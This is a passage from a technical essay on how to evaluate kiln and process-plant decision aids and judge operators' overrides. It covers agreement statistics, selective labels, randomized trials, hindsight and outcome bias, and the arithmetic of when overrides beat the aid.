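Adelman and colleagues compare the outside expert to a coach or trainer, whom people presume to be correct because of greater experience. Kiln engineers have instead used the operators as the experts. *A comparison of expert system and human operator performance for cement kiln* (1990) describes five advisory programs, built from Peray and Waddell's published rules and from watching operators work. The programs used logical rules instead of the graded memberships of fuzzy control. The researchers ran each program on logged plant data, compared its advice with the operators' actions,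 and used statistical tests to find which program matched the operators best.

This is cheap and safe, and the best match also gave the researchers evidence of which methods the operators were really using. But the raw percentage of agreement can be very misleading. Suppose operators left the fuel alone at 900 of 1,000 readings. A program that always recommends no change agrees with them 90 per cent of the time. Statisticians correct for this with measures such as Cohen's kappa,

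$\kappa = \dfrac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side recommends each action. For the program that never recommends a change, both are 0.9, so kappa is 0.

No correction of this kind can show that an aid is better than its operators. Suppose each decision has one right answer and the operators find it 80 times in 100. A perfect aid would agree with them 80 times, so it would score lower than an aid that copied all their mistakes and agreed 100 times. When the operators and the aid disagree, the score cannot show who was right, and those are the only cases in which the aid could have improved on the operators' decisions.

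Old logs are also limited because every reading depends on what the operators did earlier. If they had followed an adviser's recommendation to add coal at ten o'clock, the kiln would have been hotter at noon, and the adviser might then have recommended something different. The comparison tests one step at a time and cannot show how the kiln would have run if the adviser had made the decisions for a whole day.

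Using a better operator as the standard helps only a little. ABB (2010), which makes the kiln optimiser at Mokra, describes introducing its software at a cement plant in Adana, Turkey. After safety checks, the engineers ran a 24-hour trial of the mathematical model alongside the best operator's actions. That is only long enough for about seven passes of material through a typical kiln. Someone also had to decide who the best operator was, which itself requires a standard for judging operators.

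The cases where the aid and the operator in the log chose different actions may be more useful than the score. An evaluator can show a panel of experienced operators the readings from each case and the two actions, in random order and without saying which came from the computer. The panel may still share the habits of the people in the log. But if its members disagree about a case, the evaluator has reason not to count that case against the aid.

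### Known limits and plant results

People who disagree about the best way to run a kiln may still agree on the limits it must stay within. At the Finnish pulp mill, Järvensivu and colleagues separated the three quantities that the controller steers from three that it must keep within limits: the temperature of the lime dryer, the pressure at the cold end of the kiln, and emissions of foul-smelling sulphur compounds. An evaluator can count how often an aid's advice leads to such limits being exceeded without knowing the best advice.

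An aid that always recommends stopping the kiln would do well on this test, so passing it proves little by itself. If another program blocks unsafe set-points before they reach the plant, as at the Finnish mill, the plant may record no violations even though the aid keeps proposing unsafe set-points. The evaluator should therefore count the blocked set-points as well as the recorded violations.

A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks when violations are rare. If an aid runs for $n$ days without a violation, and the days are independent, the evaluator can be 95 per cent confident only that the daily risk is below about $3/n$. After 300 clean days, the risk could still be about 1 per cent a day, or three to four violations a year.

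Managers are usually more interested in fuel, output and quality, so suppliers tend to report how these changed. Pouliezos, Papadimitriou and Tselentis compared the energy consumption and pollution of a rotary kiln at the Larko ferronickel plant in Greece under manual operation and under F. L. Smidth's fuzzy controller. Such comparisons are difficult because operators often decide when to use the controller. If they switch it off whenever the kiln runs badly, the controller's results come from easier hours than the operators' do. The numbers in this table are invented.

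| Kiln conditions | Hours of poor clinker, controller | Hours of poor clinker, manual |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 36 of 900 (4%) | 6 of 200 (3%) |
| Disturbed | 30 of 100 (30%) | 75 of 300 (25%) |
| All hours | 66 of 1,000 (6.6%) | 81 of 500 (16.2%) |

The controller does worse than the operators in both steady and disturbed conditions, but over all hours it appears more than twice as good. The evaluator can correct this by comparing them separately in each condition, as the first two rows do. That works only if the log shows which hours were disturbed, and the operators may have noticed the disturbance from something that no instrument recorded.

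Comparing the months before and after an aid is installed avoids this bias but introduces others. Järvensivu and colleagues tested their system for five months, long enough for about 450 laboratory samples. They say that a kiln's characteristics may change during a long run, so a difference between two long periods could come from the kiln rather than the aid.

Adelman and colleagues warn that an aid also brings new roles and lines of communication, and that these changes may produce most of the benefit. They recommend comparing the reorganised plant with and without the aid. The Mokra trial did roughly this by switching the software off for a month.

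Some evaluations use calculated results instead of plant trials. *Data-Driven AI Models within a User-Defined Optimization Objective Function in Cement Production* compares a kiln's actual settings with those recommended under several optimisation strategies, and gives the difference in the objective function. Such a comparison shows how far the advice departs from current practice, but it is poor evidence of a gain because the search favours settings that the model overrates. Suppose ten settings all use exactly as much fuel as the current one, and the model's errors are independent and typically about 2 per cent. The setting that looks best will appear to save about 3 per cent on average.

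### Users' ratings

Even an aid that works is of no use to the plant if users refuse to accept it, so Adelman and colleagues count users' opinions as evidence in their own right. Their main example is R-SCREEN, an aid for the Operations Directorate of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Its users believed that it would improve decisions but doubted that it suited a crisis, and the directorate had not adopted it. The Marine Corps routinely used a very similar aid, MCCRESSA, to assess whether combat units were ready. Adelman and colleagues attribute its success to five colonels who spent a year helping to design it and chose its criteria and weights.

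The two aids came from the same general software, and if anything R-SCREEN was the more sophisticated. Adoption is therefore weak evidence of the quality of the analysis. It shows that the Marines found MCCRESSA acceptable, but not that the units it rated as ready would have fought well.

Users may also fail to notice how an aid has affected them. After each fault in the formaldehyde experiment, people rated their own understanding of the situation, and these ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. But the people with the aid scored lower on questions the experimenters asked during each fault, so a plant that relied on the ratings would have missed the difference.

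User ratings are most reliable for things users experience directly, such as whether a display is tedious or an instruction is clear. They are much less reliable for judging whether the advice was right, since users usually don't know that either.

### An aid that did not help experts

LeMay and Wild (1988), in *Why some decision aids work and others do not*, examine a computer aid that did not improve the performance of expert operators. They offer four possible reasons. One is that the aid's statistical model was wrong for the problem, so a skilled operator's own way of thinking worked better. They present data suggesting that this may be what happened.

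The other reasons concern how well the aid suited its users. The aid may have given the experts no information they didn't already have from experience. It may have strengthened their biases, because people tend to trust a computer's conclusions more than they should. Or it may have produced so many possibilities that the operators ignored most of them.

A test that only compares experts with and without the aid cannot separate these explanations, so an evaluator should also score the aid alone on the same cases. Suppose experts correctly diagnose 80 of 100 simulated faults, with or without the aid. If the aid alone gets 65 right, its model is the likely problem. If it gets the same 80 faults right as the experts, it could not have corrected any of their mistakes. If it gets 90 right, including 15 of the 20 that the experts miss, useful advice was available and the experts did not use it.

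The evaluator can then look at what happened in the cases that matter. Experts who never opened the page with the correct diagnosis probably had too much to read. If aided experts did worse than unaided ones when the aid was wrong, they probably trusted it too much. Their extra errors could cancel out gains elsewhere and leave the total at 80.

The distinction matters because training operators to rely on the aid more would help if it gets 90 and they ignore it, but would make them perform worse if it gets 65.

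### When only one result is visible

Scoring the aid alone is easy in a simulator with planted faults. At a real plant, the evaluator sees only the result of the action taken and has to guess what the alternative would have led to. Statisticians call the unseen result a missing counterfactual. When earlier decisions determine which cases have a known result, computer scientists call this the *selective labels problem*.

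Suppose an aid warns 100 times in a year that a pump bearing is about to fail. In 60 cases the operators also hear a knock, so they stop the pump and replace the bearing. In the other 40 they hear nothing and keep the pump running, and 4 of the bearings fail.

An evaluator who uses only the cases with a known result finds that the warning was right in 4 of 40, or 10 per cent. But if 48 of the 60 replaced bearings would have failed, the warning was right in 52 of all 100 cases. The aid looks bad because the operators were good at picking out the real faults, and the failures they prevented were never recorded.

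The aid can just as easily look better than it is. If the evaluator counts every stopped pump as a failure prevented, the warning appears to be right 64 times in 100. Without further evidence, the evaluator can conclude from the log only that the true figure is between 4 and 64.

Mechanics can narrow this range by opening the old bearings and looking for damage. But some decisions leave nothing to inspect; nobody can examine the clinker that a different coal setting would have produced. Matching each stopped pump with a similar one that kept running also fails, because the operators relied on a knock that is not in the log.

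### Trials on a running plant

One safe way to begin is to run the aid silently, so that it receives live readings and stores its advice but the operators do not see it. Since nobody acts on the advice, a silent run has the same weakness as an old log. Where the advice differs from what the operators did, the record does not show what would have happened if they had followed it. *Online Learning Control Strategies for Industrial Processes*, a 2025 study, has the same limit because it compared its controller's advice with logged production batches.

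Silent running is much better at testing predictions. The evaluator enters the action the operator actually took into the aid's model and later compares the forecast with the readings, so no one needs to know the best action. If the operator opened the heated tank's valve by a tenth and the model predicted a rise of 9 °C, an actual rise of 8 °C counts against the model whether or not opening the valve was wise. However, the test covers only the kinds of action operators take, and it does not show how they would respond to the advice.

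Withholding advice from the operators can also be dangerous. If the stored advice includes a warning that the tank is about to overflow, the evaluator cannot reasonably let it overflow to keep the comparison clean. The team should agree beforehand which warnings will go to the operators, and then treat those cases separately.

The next step is usually to use the aid on a small part of the plant, or for decisions that are easy to reverse. At Adana, ABB started with the kiln, the calciner (which heats the raw material before the kiln) and the clinker cooler, and added two more modules after performance tests. Staged use limits the damage from a bad aid, but success at one stage is weak evidence that the aid will work at a harder one. For example, an aid that has worked through six months of steady operation may still fail during start-up.

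Only random assignment addresses the missing results directly. If a coin toss determines whether operators use the aid each day, difficult days are equally likely to occur with or without it, including days that are difficult for reasons nobody recorded. Mietkiewicz and colleagues report that they divided their volunteers into two groups but do not say whether they did so at random. If they did not, part of the difference in speed could come from differences between the people in the two groups.

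On a kiln, the coin should decide for whole days at least, and the evaluator should discard about the first four hours after each switch, when the clinker still reflects the previous day's settings. A rough formula for the number of days needed on each side is

$n \approx \dfrac{16\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$

where $\sigma$ is the usual day-to-day variation and $\delta$ is the effect to detect. This gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect with the usual test of significance. If fuel use per tonne varies by 3 per cent from day to day and the aid saves 1 per cent, the trial needs 144 days with the aid and 144 without it.

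Randomising single decisions gives results sooner when the effects appear quickly, as on an extruder. The operator first names two settings that are both acceptable, and the computer picks between them at random and records the probability it used. The evaluator can then estimate how the aid's choice would do if the operator always followed it:

$\hat{V} = \dfrac{1}{n}\sum_i \dfrac{m_i r_i}{p_i}$

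Here $m_i$ is 1 if run $i$ used the aid's setting and 0 otherwise, $r_i$ is 1 if the plastic was good and 0 if not, and $p_i$ is the probability of choosing the aid's setting. Dividing by $p_i$ makes each run that used the aid's setting also count for similar runs that did not.

Suppose the computer uses the aid's setting in half of 100 runs with a familiar plastic, and 45 of those 50 runs are good. The operators are more cautious with a new plastic, so the computer uses the aid's setting in only 10 of another 100 runs, and 6 of those are good. The simple success rate is 51 out of 60, or 85 per cent. The formula gives $(45/0.5 + 6/0.1)/200$, or 75 per cent, because it weights the new plastic by its actual share of the runs, which is half. The estimate is also fragile, because it counts each of the six good runs with the new plastic as ten.

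This method does not work where the probability is zero. No responsible manager would decide at random whether to keep a knocking pump running beside a tank of methanol, so the evaluator has to go back to simulators and damaged bearings for the most dangerous decisions.

A fair comparison can be hard even when the danger is small. Lademann and colleagues found this when their factory runs with the new and old controllers began from different states. Pairing runs that start from similar states, and tossing a coin to decide which controller goes first, would remove much of that problem, though a factory may have to wait a long time for similar states to recur.

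Testing is also harder on a power grid because one operator's actions affect the others. If giving AI to some operators makes the others' work harder, as in RAND's 2025 simulations, a trial that gave the aid to a random half of the operators would compare them with people whose performance the aid had worsened. The operators with the aid could do better than those without it even if the grid as a whole did worse. The trial would therefore have to randomize the whole grid at a time, giving the aid to all of its operators or none.

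## Judging an operator when the best action is unknown

A plant that misjudges an aid may waste money on it or discard a useful tool, but if it misjudges an operator, it may punish someone for doing the job well, and the other operators will notice. Both judgements are difficult because no one knows what would have happened under a different action. Calling an action an error means comparing it with what the operator should have done, so a reviewer first needs a standard for that.

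### One override on a night shift

Suppose a cement kiln is making 90 tonnes of clinker an hour, and the decision aid recommends changing nothing. The operator watches the burning-zone camera and sees the flow of clinker thin out and then surge. The fan pressure has drifted a little but is still in its normal range. She suspects a ring, which is a crust of half-melted material that can build up inside the kiln, hold back the flow, and then give way and flood the clinker cooler. She rejects the advice and cuts production by a third for six hours, so the plant makes 180 tonnes less clinker.

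Nothing floods the cooler. Either a ring wore away in small pieces that look like ordinary clinker, or there was no ring and the operator gave up 180 tonnes of output for nothing. Her manager will never know which, but has to decide whether she made an error.

Judged by the result, she did badly, because the accounts show lost production and no damage. But they would look the same if she had saved the cooler. Suppose a flooded cooler would have stopped the kiln for two days, at a cost of 4,320 tonnes, and the cut was certain to prevent it. The cut was then worth making if the chance of a flood was above

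$\frac{180}{4320} = \frac{1}{24}$

or about 4 per cent. If the chance was 1 in 12, the cut was clearly right, yet in 11 cases out of 12 it would have prevented nothing. If managers judge operators by results, operators will learn to leave the kiln alone and hope.

The plant's written procedure gives a different reason to blame her. It requires a cut when the fan pressure passes a limit, and the pressure had not reached that limit. Operators can read a procedure beforehand, and a verdict based on it does not depend on luck. However, a procedure is limited by what its author foresaw, and the author may have chosen fan pressure before the plant had a camera. The same document may also make operators responsible for protecting the kiln, in which case waiting could have violated the procedure too.

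If a manager judges an operator by whether she agreed with the aid, every disagreement counts as her mistake. This standard is flawed because it ignores all other facts, including whether she saw a clinker surge or was bored and guessing. If the aid receives no camera image, her disagreement may only show that she had more evidence.

The remaining standard is what a competent person could have known at the time. In the chapter *Human Decision Making*, Fischhoff describes good decision making as making the best of what is or could be known when deciding, and does not hold people responsible for bad luck afterwards. By this standard, an operator is also judged on information she could have checked. Suppose a scanner outside the kiln measures the temperature of the steel shell, and a ring of thick crust shows up as a cool band. If the operator checked the scanner and saw a cool band, the cut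 was reasonable. If she had two minutes to check and did not, the manager can fairly criticise her even if there was a ring.

This is the best of the four standards because the reviewer judges the operator by the evidence she had and what she did with it. Its weakness is that the reviewer has to imagine how things looked at 2 a.m. while already knowing the outcome.

### What knowing the outcome does to a reviewer

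*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, reports three experiments on this problem. In the first, people read a description of about 150 words of an unfamiliar event, such as a war between British and Gurkha forces that began in 1814. They then gave a probability to each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the description. Four other groups also read a final sentence that named one of the outcomes as the true one, and for three of these groups the sentence was false.

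People who were told no outcome gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8 per cent, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2 per cent. In all 24 such comparisons in the experiment, people who were told an outcome rated it more likely than people who were told none, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The reported outcome also changed which facts seemed important. People told of a British victory gave more weight to the officers having learned caution from early defeats than people told of a Gurkha victory did.

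Raising the probability is not necessarily a mistake, since people can learn something about a situation from its outcome. This justification is weaker for the other two experiments. In one, 80 students read an outcome but had to answer as they would have without knowing it. Reading the outcome still raised the probability they gave it by 9.2 points. In the other, students guessed the answers of people who did not know the outcome. Those who had read an outcome guessed a probability for it 8.7 points higher than those who had not.

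Attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results. FORRT's online atlas entry, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one successful replication of the experiment on ignoring the outcome, with 890 participants. It also lists two failures, one of them a preregistered study from 2025. The size of the effect is uncertain, so the 10.8 points can't be assumed to apply to a kiln. But when the threshold for cutting production is about 4 per cent, a shift of only a few points could make a sensible cut look wasteful.

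Hindsight bias distorts a reviewer's estimate of how probable the outcome was. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) told people the probabilities to look for an effect separate from hindsight bias. Twenty students rated decisions from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a man of 55 with chest pain could have a heart operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients died from it. The students read versions that varied in whether he or his physician chose the operation and whether it succeeded or killed him.

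*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated this case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The table shows the average ratings.

| Study | Who decided | Operation succeeded | Operation failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baron and Hershey | Physician | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Baron and Hershey | Patient | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Aiyer and colleagues | Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 |
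| Aiyer and colleagues | Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 |

The decision and the odds were identical in each row, so the outcome should have made no difference. Baron and Hershey asked eight of their students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but those seven still showed the bias. Most people in the larger study thought that outcomes should count. A plant that wants fair reviews may therefore have to persuade its reviewers that outcomes should not count, and also help them apply that belief.

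Another of Baron and Hershey's experiments is closer to the kiln operator's case because it concerned the rejected option. People rated a man's decision to take a certain \$200 over an 80 per cent chance of \$300, this time on a scale from 30 to −30. They gave it 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 if it would have paid \$300. The kiln operator also took the cautious option. Nobody can find out how the riskier option would have turned out, so her rating may depend on which outcome the manager finds easier to picture.

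Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes are sometimes fair evidence. If a reviewer doesn't know what the decision maker knew, a bad outcome is a reason to suspect a bad decision. People can also learn the odds from the outcomes of a series of similar decisions. That helps less with overrides, because once an operator cuts production, a reviewer can't see what would have happened otherwise. The nights when operators saw the same surging clinker and didn't cut production are much more informative.

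### Variability that also keeps the plant running

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, think this kind of inquiry often starts from the wrong assumption. They argue that systems mostly function because people vary how they work to make up for gaps in the design, but that human factors has treated this variation as a defect to remove by training, procedures, design and automation. They distinguish "work-as-imagined", which is what designers and managers assume happens, from "work-as-done", and say the two always differ.

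In a study of heart operations by Cook and Woods, a new monitor did not readily show rapid changes in blood pressure, so before each operation technicians connected and labelled the cables, reset the sensors and rearranged the display. Staff came to call the result the "normal" screen, although someone had to rebuild it every time. An inspector who compared this routine with the designers' intentions would have found a deviation in every operation, but the teams relied on the routine to follow the patient's blood pressure.

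Hollnagel and Dekker also say there is ample evidence that breaking a rule can be safer than following it, particularly in unusual situations. They cite the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which software pushed the nose down. Nobody had told the pilots that the software existed, so they had no suitable script to follow.

The kiln operator's habit of trusting the camera over the fan pressure may have prevented stoppages on other nights. Reviews usually begin after a loss, so her manager mostly sees the habit when it has led to one. This is a good reason not to treat a deviation as proof of error.

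It does not show that any particular deviation helped. The freedom that lets one operator act on a surge in the clinker also lets another skip a check. Hollnagel and Dekker themselves want variability kept "within acceptable limits" without enforcing compliance, so somebody still has to decide what is acceptable. They suggest asking workers why it makes sense to work as they do. That is a good way to discover a sound reason, but a reviewer also needs to know what to do when the reason is poor.

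### When an override is negligent

Suppose instead that the operator never looked at the camera, cut production because a slower kiln needs less attention, and then left the control room for six hours. She would be negligent even if there had been a ring and the cut had saved the cooler, although a manager who judged only by results might thank her.

To tell the two cases apart, a reviewer can reconstruct what the instruments showed at 2 a.m., leave out everything that came later, and ask several operators from other shifts what they would have checked and done. Giving them the whole story and asking them to ignore the ending is not enough, because Fischhoff's students could not do that. The reviewer should also mix the case with records of ordinary nights, or the panel will guess that something went wrong.

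If some of the panel would also have cut production, it is hard to call the cut negligent. If none of them would have, the reviewer should ask the operator what she noticed, since she may have heard or seen something that no instrument recorded. The case for negligence becomes strong if she cannot name any observation, skipped a quick check that could have changed her mind, or knowingly crossed a safety limit without a reason. A note written during the shift, such as "flow surging, suspect ring, will look again at 3", is better evidence than an explanation the next day because she wrote it before she knew the result.

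Expert reviewers can agree to some extent on whether an operator acted appropriately. In *Peer reviewer agreement for major anesthetic mishaps* (1988), 42 anaesthetists reviewed 48 reports and agreed more than chance would explain on whether the care was appropriate and whether there was human error. But every report described a mishap, so shared hindsight bias could account for some of the agreement.

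A plant can test whether knowing the outcome changes how its reviewers judge an operator. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) took 21 cases of harm under anaesthesia and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They then asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care. A plant could similarly write two endings for the same night shift, give each to half of its reviewers, and compare the ratings.

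### What a manager can measure

Reviewing one night in this way takes a lot of work and provides little evidence of the operator's general ability. Some measures of that ability do not require knowing the best action.

The simplest measures of an operator are how often the kiln exceeds its agreed limits on her shifts and how quickly she brings it back. As with an aid, the manager should compare results only under similar conditions. He should also look at output, because an operator can stay within the limits by running the kiln half empty.

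Another is what information she looks for before acting. A computer can log which screens she opens, but more searching is not always better. In one of Baron and Hershey's cases, a woman has a 5 per cent chance of a cancer, and she and her physician have agreed to treat it at once only if the chance is at least 20 per cent. An X-ray detects 80 per cent of cancers and gives a false alarm in 20 per cent of healthy people. After a positive X-ray, the chance of cancer is

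$\frac{0.05 \times 0.8}{0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times 0.2} \approx 0.17$

which is still below 20 per cent. The X-ray cannot change the treatment, so the physician should not order it. On the scale from 30 to −30, people nevertheless gave physicians who ordered it 11.2 or 16.8, depending on the outcome, and physicians who did not −9.3 or −1.0. A manager who counts opened screens could make the same mistake. It is fairer to count only checks that could have changed the decision.

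The manager can also measure an operator's consistency by showing her the same readings twice, some weeks apart, and comparing her answers. If she cuts production sharply one time and raises it the next, at least one answer was probably poor, even if nobody knows which. The manager needs to disguise the repeated case, because many of Baron and Hershey's students said they had remembered their earlier ratings and repeated them. Consistency is weaker evidence of good judgment than inconsistency is of poor judgment, since an operator can make the same mistake every time.

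An operator is well calibrated if her stated confidence matches how often she is right. If she says she is 80 per cent sure on 50 occasions, she should be right about 40 times. Measuring this requires questions whose answers someone eventually learns, such as whether the next laboratory sample will pass. Calibration alone is easy to achieve, though. If 80 per cent of samples pass, someone who says "80 per cent" every time will be perfectly calibrated but won't help anyone tell which samples are likely to fail.

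Sheridan proposed a plot that separates skill from confidence, although he had not yet tried it. People predict whether each of their actions will succeed, and the researcher compares how often they predicted success for the actions that worked and for those that failed. Suppose 80 of an operator's adjustments work and 20 do not, and she predicted success for 72 of the 80 (90 per cent) and 5 of the 20 (25 per cent). She can tell fairly well which adjustments will work. Someone who is merely confident might predict success for 95 per cent of both groups.

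Simulated faults can test operators as well as aids in situations that are too rare or dangerous to wait for. The trainer can measure how long an operator takes to notice the fault, whether she finds the cause, and whether she keeps the plant within its limits. All operators may score better than they would in a real plant, because people in a simulator expect trouble.

### Whether operators add information to the data

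An operator may be useful even if her decisions are less accurate than a computer's. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a test for this. It asks whether people's judgements contain information about the outcome that the recorded data do not. In symbols, the hypothesis that they add nothing is

$Y \perp \hat{Y} \mid X$

where $Y$ is the outcome, $\hat{Y}$ is the person's judgement and $X$ is the recorded data. It means that once someone has the data, hearing the judgement as well does not help to predict the outcome.

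The test pairs cases that have identical data and swaps the judgements made on them. Suppose two patients have the same recorded values, and the doctor admits the first to hospital and sends the second home. If only the first needs hospital care, the doctor got both right, and swapping the decisions would make both wrong. If doctors' judgements add no information about the outcome beyond the recorded data, swaps should reduce errors as often as they increase them.

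Alur and colleagues applied this to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or gut. Doctors often judge the risk to such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine facts such as pulse and blood pressure. The researchers counted a patient as needing admission if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return within 30 days.

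The doctors admitted 86 per cent of patients and were right in 55 per cent of cases. A rule that admitted everyone with a score above 1 would have admitted 80 per cent and been right in 60 per cent of cases. The doctors caught 99 per cent of the patients who needed admission, and the rule would have caught 98 per cent. On these figures alone, a hospital might conclude that the doctors added nothing.

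The test showed that the doctors' decisions added something beyond the nine values. In 1,000 pairs of patients with the same nine values, swapping the decisions increased the errors in 42 pairs, reduced them in 2, and made no difference in the rest. If the doctors had added nothing, this result would be as unlikely as getting at most two tails in 44 coin tosses, which happens about once in 18 billion attempts.

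The result shows that the doctors used information beyond those nine facts. A computer might also have been able to use that information, such as whether the patient was taking blood thinners, which the score leaves out. The result applies to the doctors as a group, so some of them may have contributed nothing. If a test of this kind finds no added information, there may have been too few matching pairs to detect it.

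The test does not allow for judgements that change the outcome, which is a larger problem in a control room than it was in the hospitals. There, a different specialist usually decided on urgent treatment, and the researchers could see whether discharged patients came back. The kiln operator's cut may be the reason no ring gave way, yet that outcome would make her judgement look mistaken.

A plant can avoid this by asking operators to forecast something they can no longer affect, such as the laboratory result for a sample already taken. Matching dozens of continuous readings is hard, but Alur and colleagues note that $X$ can also be a particular program's prediction. The plant would then pair samples with the same forecast from the aid, swap the operators' forecasts within each pair, and see whether the errors increase. This would show whether the operators know anything useful that isn't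 reflected in the aid's forecasts, at least about clinker quality.

### Override rates and agreement scores

Most plants have a much cheaper figure, which is how often each operator rejects the aid's advice. With $a$ again the share of advice that is right, and $f$ and $h$ the shares of right and wrong advice that the operator rejects, her override rate is

$R = af + (1 - a)h$

Two operators can have the same override rate but differ in accuracy. Suppose the aid is wrong in 10 cases out of 100. One operator rejects exactly those 10, while another accepts them and rejects 10 good recommendations. Both have an override rate of 10 per cent, but the first has made no mistakes and the second has made 20. A falling override rate is as ambiguous as the drop in manual interventions at the Fadhili gas plant.

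Fischhoff's chapter lists more useful questions about overrides: when people think of overriding at all, how valid the cues that prompt them are, and how much better their judgement is than the aid's. A manager can start to answer the second question by recording the reason for each override, then checking which kinds of reason tend to be followed by evidence of a real fault.

Rewarding agreement with the aid is worse than counting overrides, because it changes what operators do. Suppose the aid makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. An operator who catches 40 of these and mistakenly rejects 10 good ones agrees with the aid 95 per cent of the time. Her colleague accepts everything without looking and scores 100 per cent. If their bonuses depend on this score, checking the advice cannot raise them. Operators gain a point for accepting good advice whether or not they check it, and they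 lose a point if they reject bad advice to protect the plant.

A person is employed in that job largely to make corrections like these 40, but the bonus gives her a financial reason not to make them. The log will then show that she accepted almost all of the aid's recommendations, which a manager could easily mistake for proof that the aid is reliable.

Testing operators in a simulator is better than paying them a bonus for overrides, which would only encourage needless ones. The test could, for example, mix 20 wrong recommendations with 200 sound ones and measure the fraction of wrong ones that an operator catches, $h$, and the fraction of sound ones that she rejects, $f$. She can do well on both measures only by checking the advice.

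## Whether people supply what the model lacks

An operator who does well in such a simulator test can tell good advice from bad, but the plant still has to decide whether her overrides make its decisions better overall. The usual argument is that the aid's model has gaps and a person fills them. Kaliardos and Hansman give a version of it when they suggest people for decisions that nobody can reduce to rules, because experts can sense when something they expected is missing. Written out in full, the argument needs five premises:

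1. The process model or the objective function has gaps.
2. Some of these gaps affect decisions at the plant.
3. The operator knows something that covers them.
4. The operator can tell when to use that knowledge and when to follow the aid.
5. Good overrides gain more than mistaken ones lose.

The operator may lack the same information as the model. People who defend her often argue only that a kiln model has gaps and that some of them matter, which hardly anyone disputes. If the heated tank's outlet is blocked and she sits in a distant control room with only the thermometer, she has no more information about the water level than the aid does. Premise 3 holds only if she is close enough to see water on the floor.

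Knowing more than the model may not be enough either. The emergency doctors in Alur and colleagues' study knew things that the standard score left out. They missed slightly fewer patients who needed admission than a rule based on the score alone did, but they were right less often.

### If the model and objective were complete

Some people argue conversely that a complete model and objective would make the operator unnecessary. Given enough computing power, this is true almost by definition for choosing actions, because an operator who overrode the action with the highest expected score could at best match that score on average. A complete scoring standard would let a controller replace the aid for the same reason. The psychologists Kahneman and Klein add in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that algorithms also outperform people in very predictable settings, such as automatic transport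 at airports, because people's attention occasionally lapses.

The claim is much weaker for the other things operators do. Kaliardos and Hansman's reasons for not reducing a decision to rules include the cost of information, moral judgement and responsibility. A plant's managers may know exactly which sensors it lacks and still find it cheaper to employ someone to walk round and look. A community may want a person to answer for a dangerous decision even if a program would decide better.

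Somebody also has to notice when a complete model becomes incomplete, for example because the plant has changed quarries. Partly for this reason, Kahneman and Klein want people to keep supervising any algorithm that replaces human judgement. But the supervisor could review results once a week without approving each change of fuel.

### How often an override has to be right

The simplest case is a choice between two actions, such as cutting production or leaving it alone. Again, $a$ is the aid's accuracy, and $f$ and $h$ are the shares of right and wrong advice that the operator rejects. With only two options, rejecting wrong advice always gives the right answer and rejecting right advice always gives the wrong one. The operator and aid together are therefore right in a share

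$P = a(1 - f) + (1 - a)h$

of cases. This is better than the aid alone if $P > a$, which simplifies to

$(1 - a)h > af \quad\text{or}\quad \dfrac{h}{f} > \dfrac{a}{1 - a}$

In words, more than half of her overrides have to be right.

| Aid's accuracy | $h/f$ must exceed | If $h$ is 60%, $f$ must stay below |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 15% |
| 90% | 9 | 6.7% |
| 95% | 19 | 3.2% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.6% |

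When advice is 95 per cent accurate, the operator's rejections do more good than harm only if she rejects wrong advice at more than 19 times the rate she rejects right advice. In 1,000 recommendations, 50 are wrong. If she catches 30 of those, she must reject fewer than 30 of the 950 right ones.

The same ratio applies to whatever prompts her to override. Suppose surging clinker is ten times as common when the aid is wrong as when it is right. If she overrides a 95 per cent accurate aid every time she sees surging clinker, about two in three of her overrides will be mistakes.

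Overall accuracy, however, can make the requirement look harder to meet than it is. If an aid is right 99 per cent of the time in steady operation and 60 per cent of the time during start-up, and a tenth of the decisions fall in start-up, its overall accuracy is about 95 per cent. But the required ratio during start-up is only 1.5, so an operator who overrides the aid only in that period needs to be just a little better than chance at spotting its mistakes.

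Costs matter too. Let $L$ be what a right override saves and $l$ what a mistaken one loses. Overrides then pay if

$\dfrac{h}{f} > \dfrac{a}{1 - a} \times \dfrac{l}{L}$

On the kiln from the night shift, a needless cut lost 180 tonnes of clinker. A cut that prevented a flooded cooler would have saved 4,320 − 180 = 4,140 tonnes, or 23 times as much. If a flood follows in 1 per cent of the cases where the aid advises no change, this difference lowers the required ratio from 99 to 99 ÷ 23 = 4.3.

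If a flood follows in 5 per cent of those cases, the ratio falls to 0.83, so even an operator who overrode at random would save clinker on average. That saving is weak evidence of the operator's skill, because it arises from the aid ignoring the loss from a flood. Once somebody adds that loss to its objective function, the aid will recommend more cuts itself, and the operator will need better grounds than chance to improve on its recommendations.

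### An example in which discretion lowers accuracy

Most plant decisions have more than two options, so an operator who rejects bad advice still has to find something better. Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (2013), in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, a reissue of a paper from the late 1980s, work through an example with assumed figures. An aid is right 70 per cent of the time, and its user is right 60 per cent of the time without it. The user accepts half of the advice but cannot tell which half is good. After rejecting advice, the user has less time left and is right only 40 per cent of the time. Together they are right in

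$0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.55$

or 55 per cent of cases, which is worse than either of them alone.

If the user accepts 70 per cent of the right advice and 30 per cent of the wrong advice, the figure rises to 66 per cent. Lehner and colleagues say that this more than makes up for the drawbacks of considering and rejecting advice, but the figure is still below the 70 per cent that the user would get by always following the aid.

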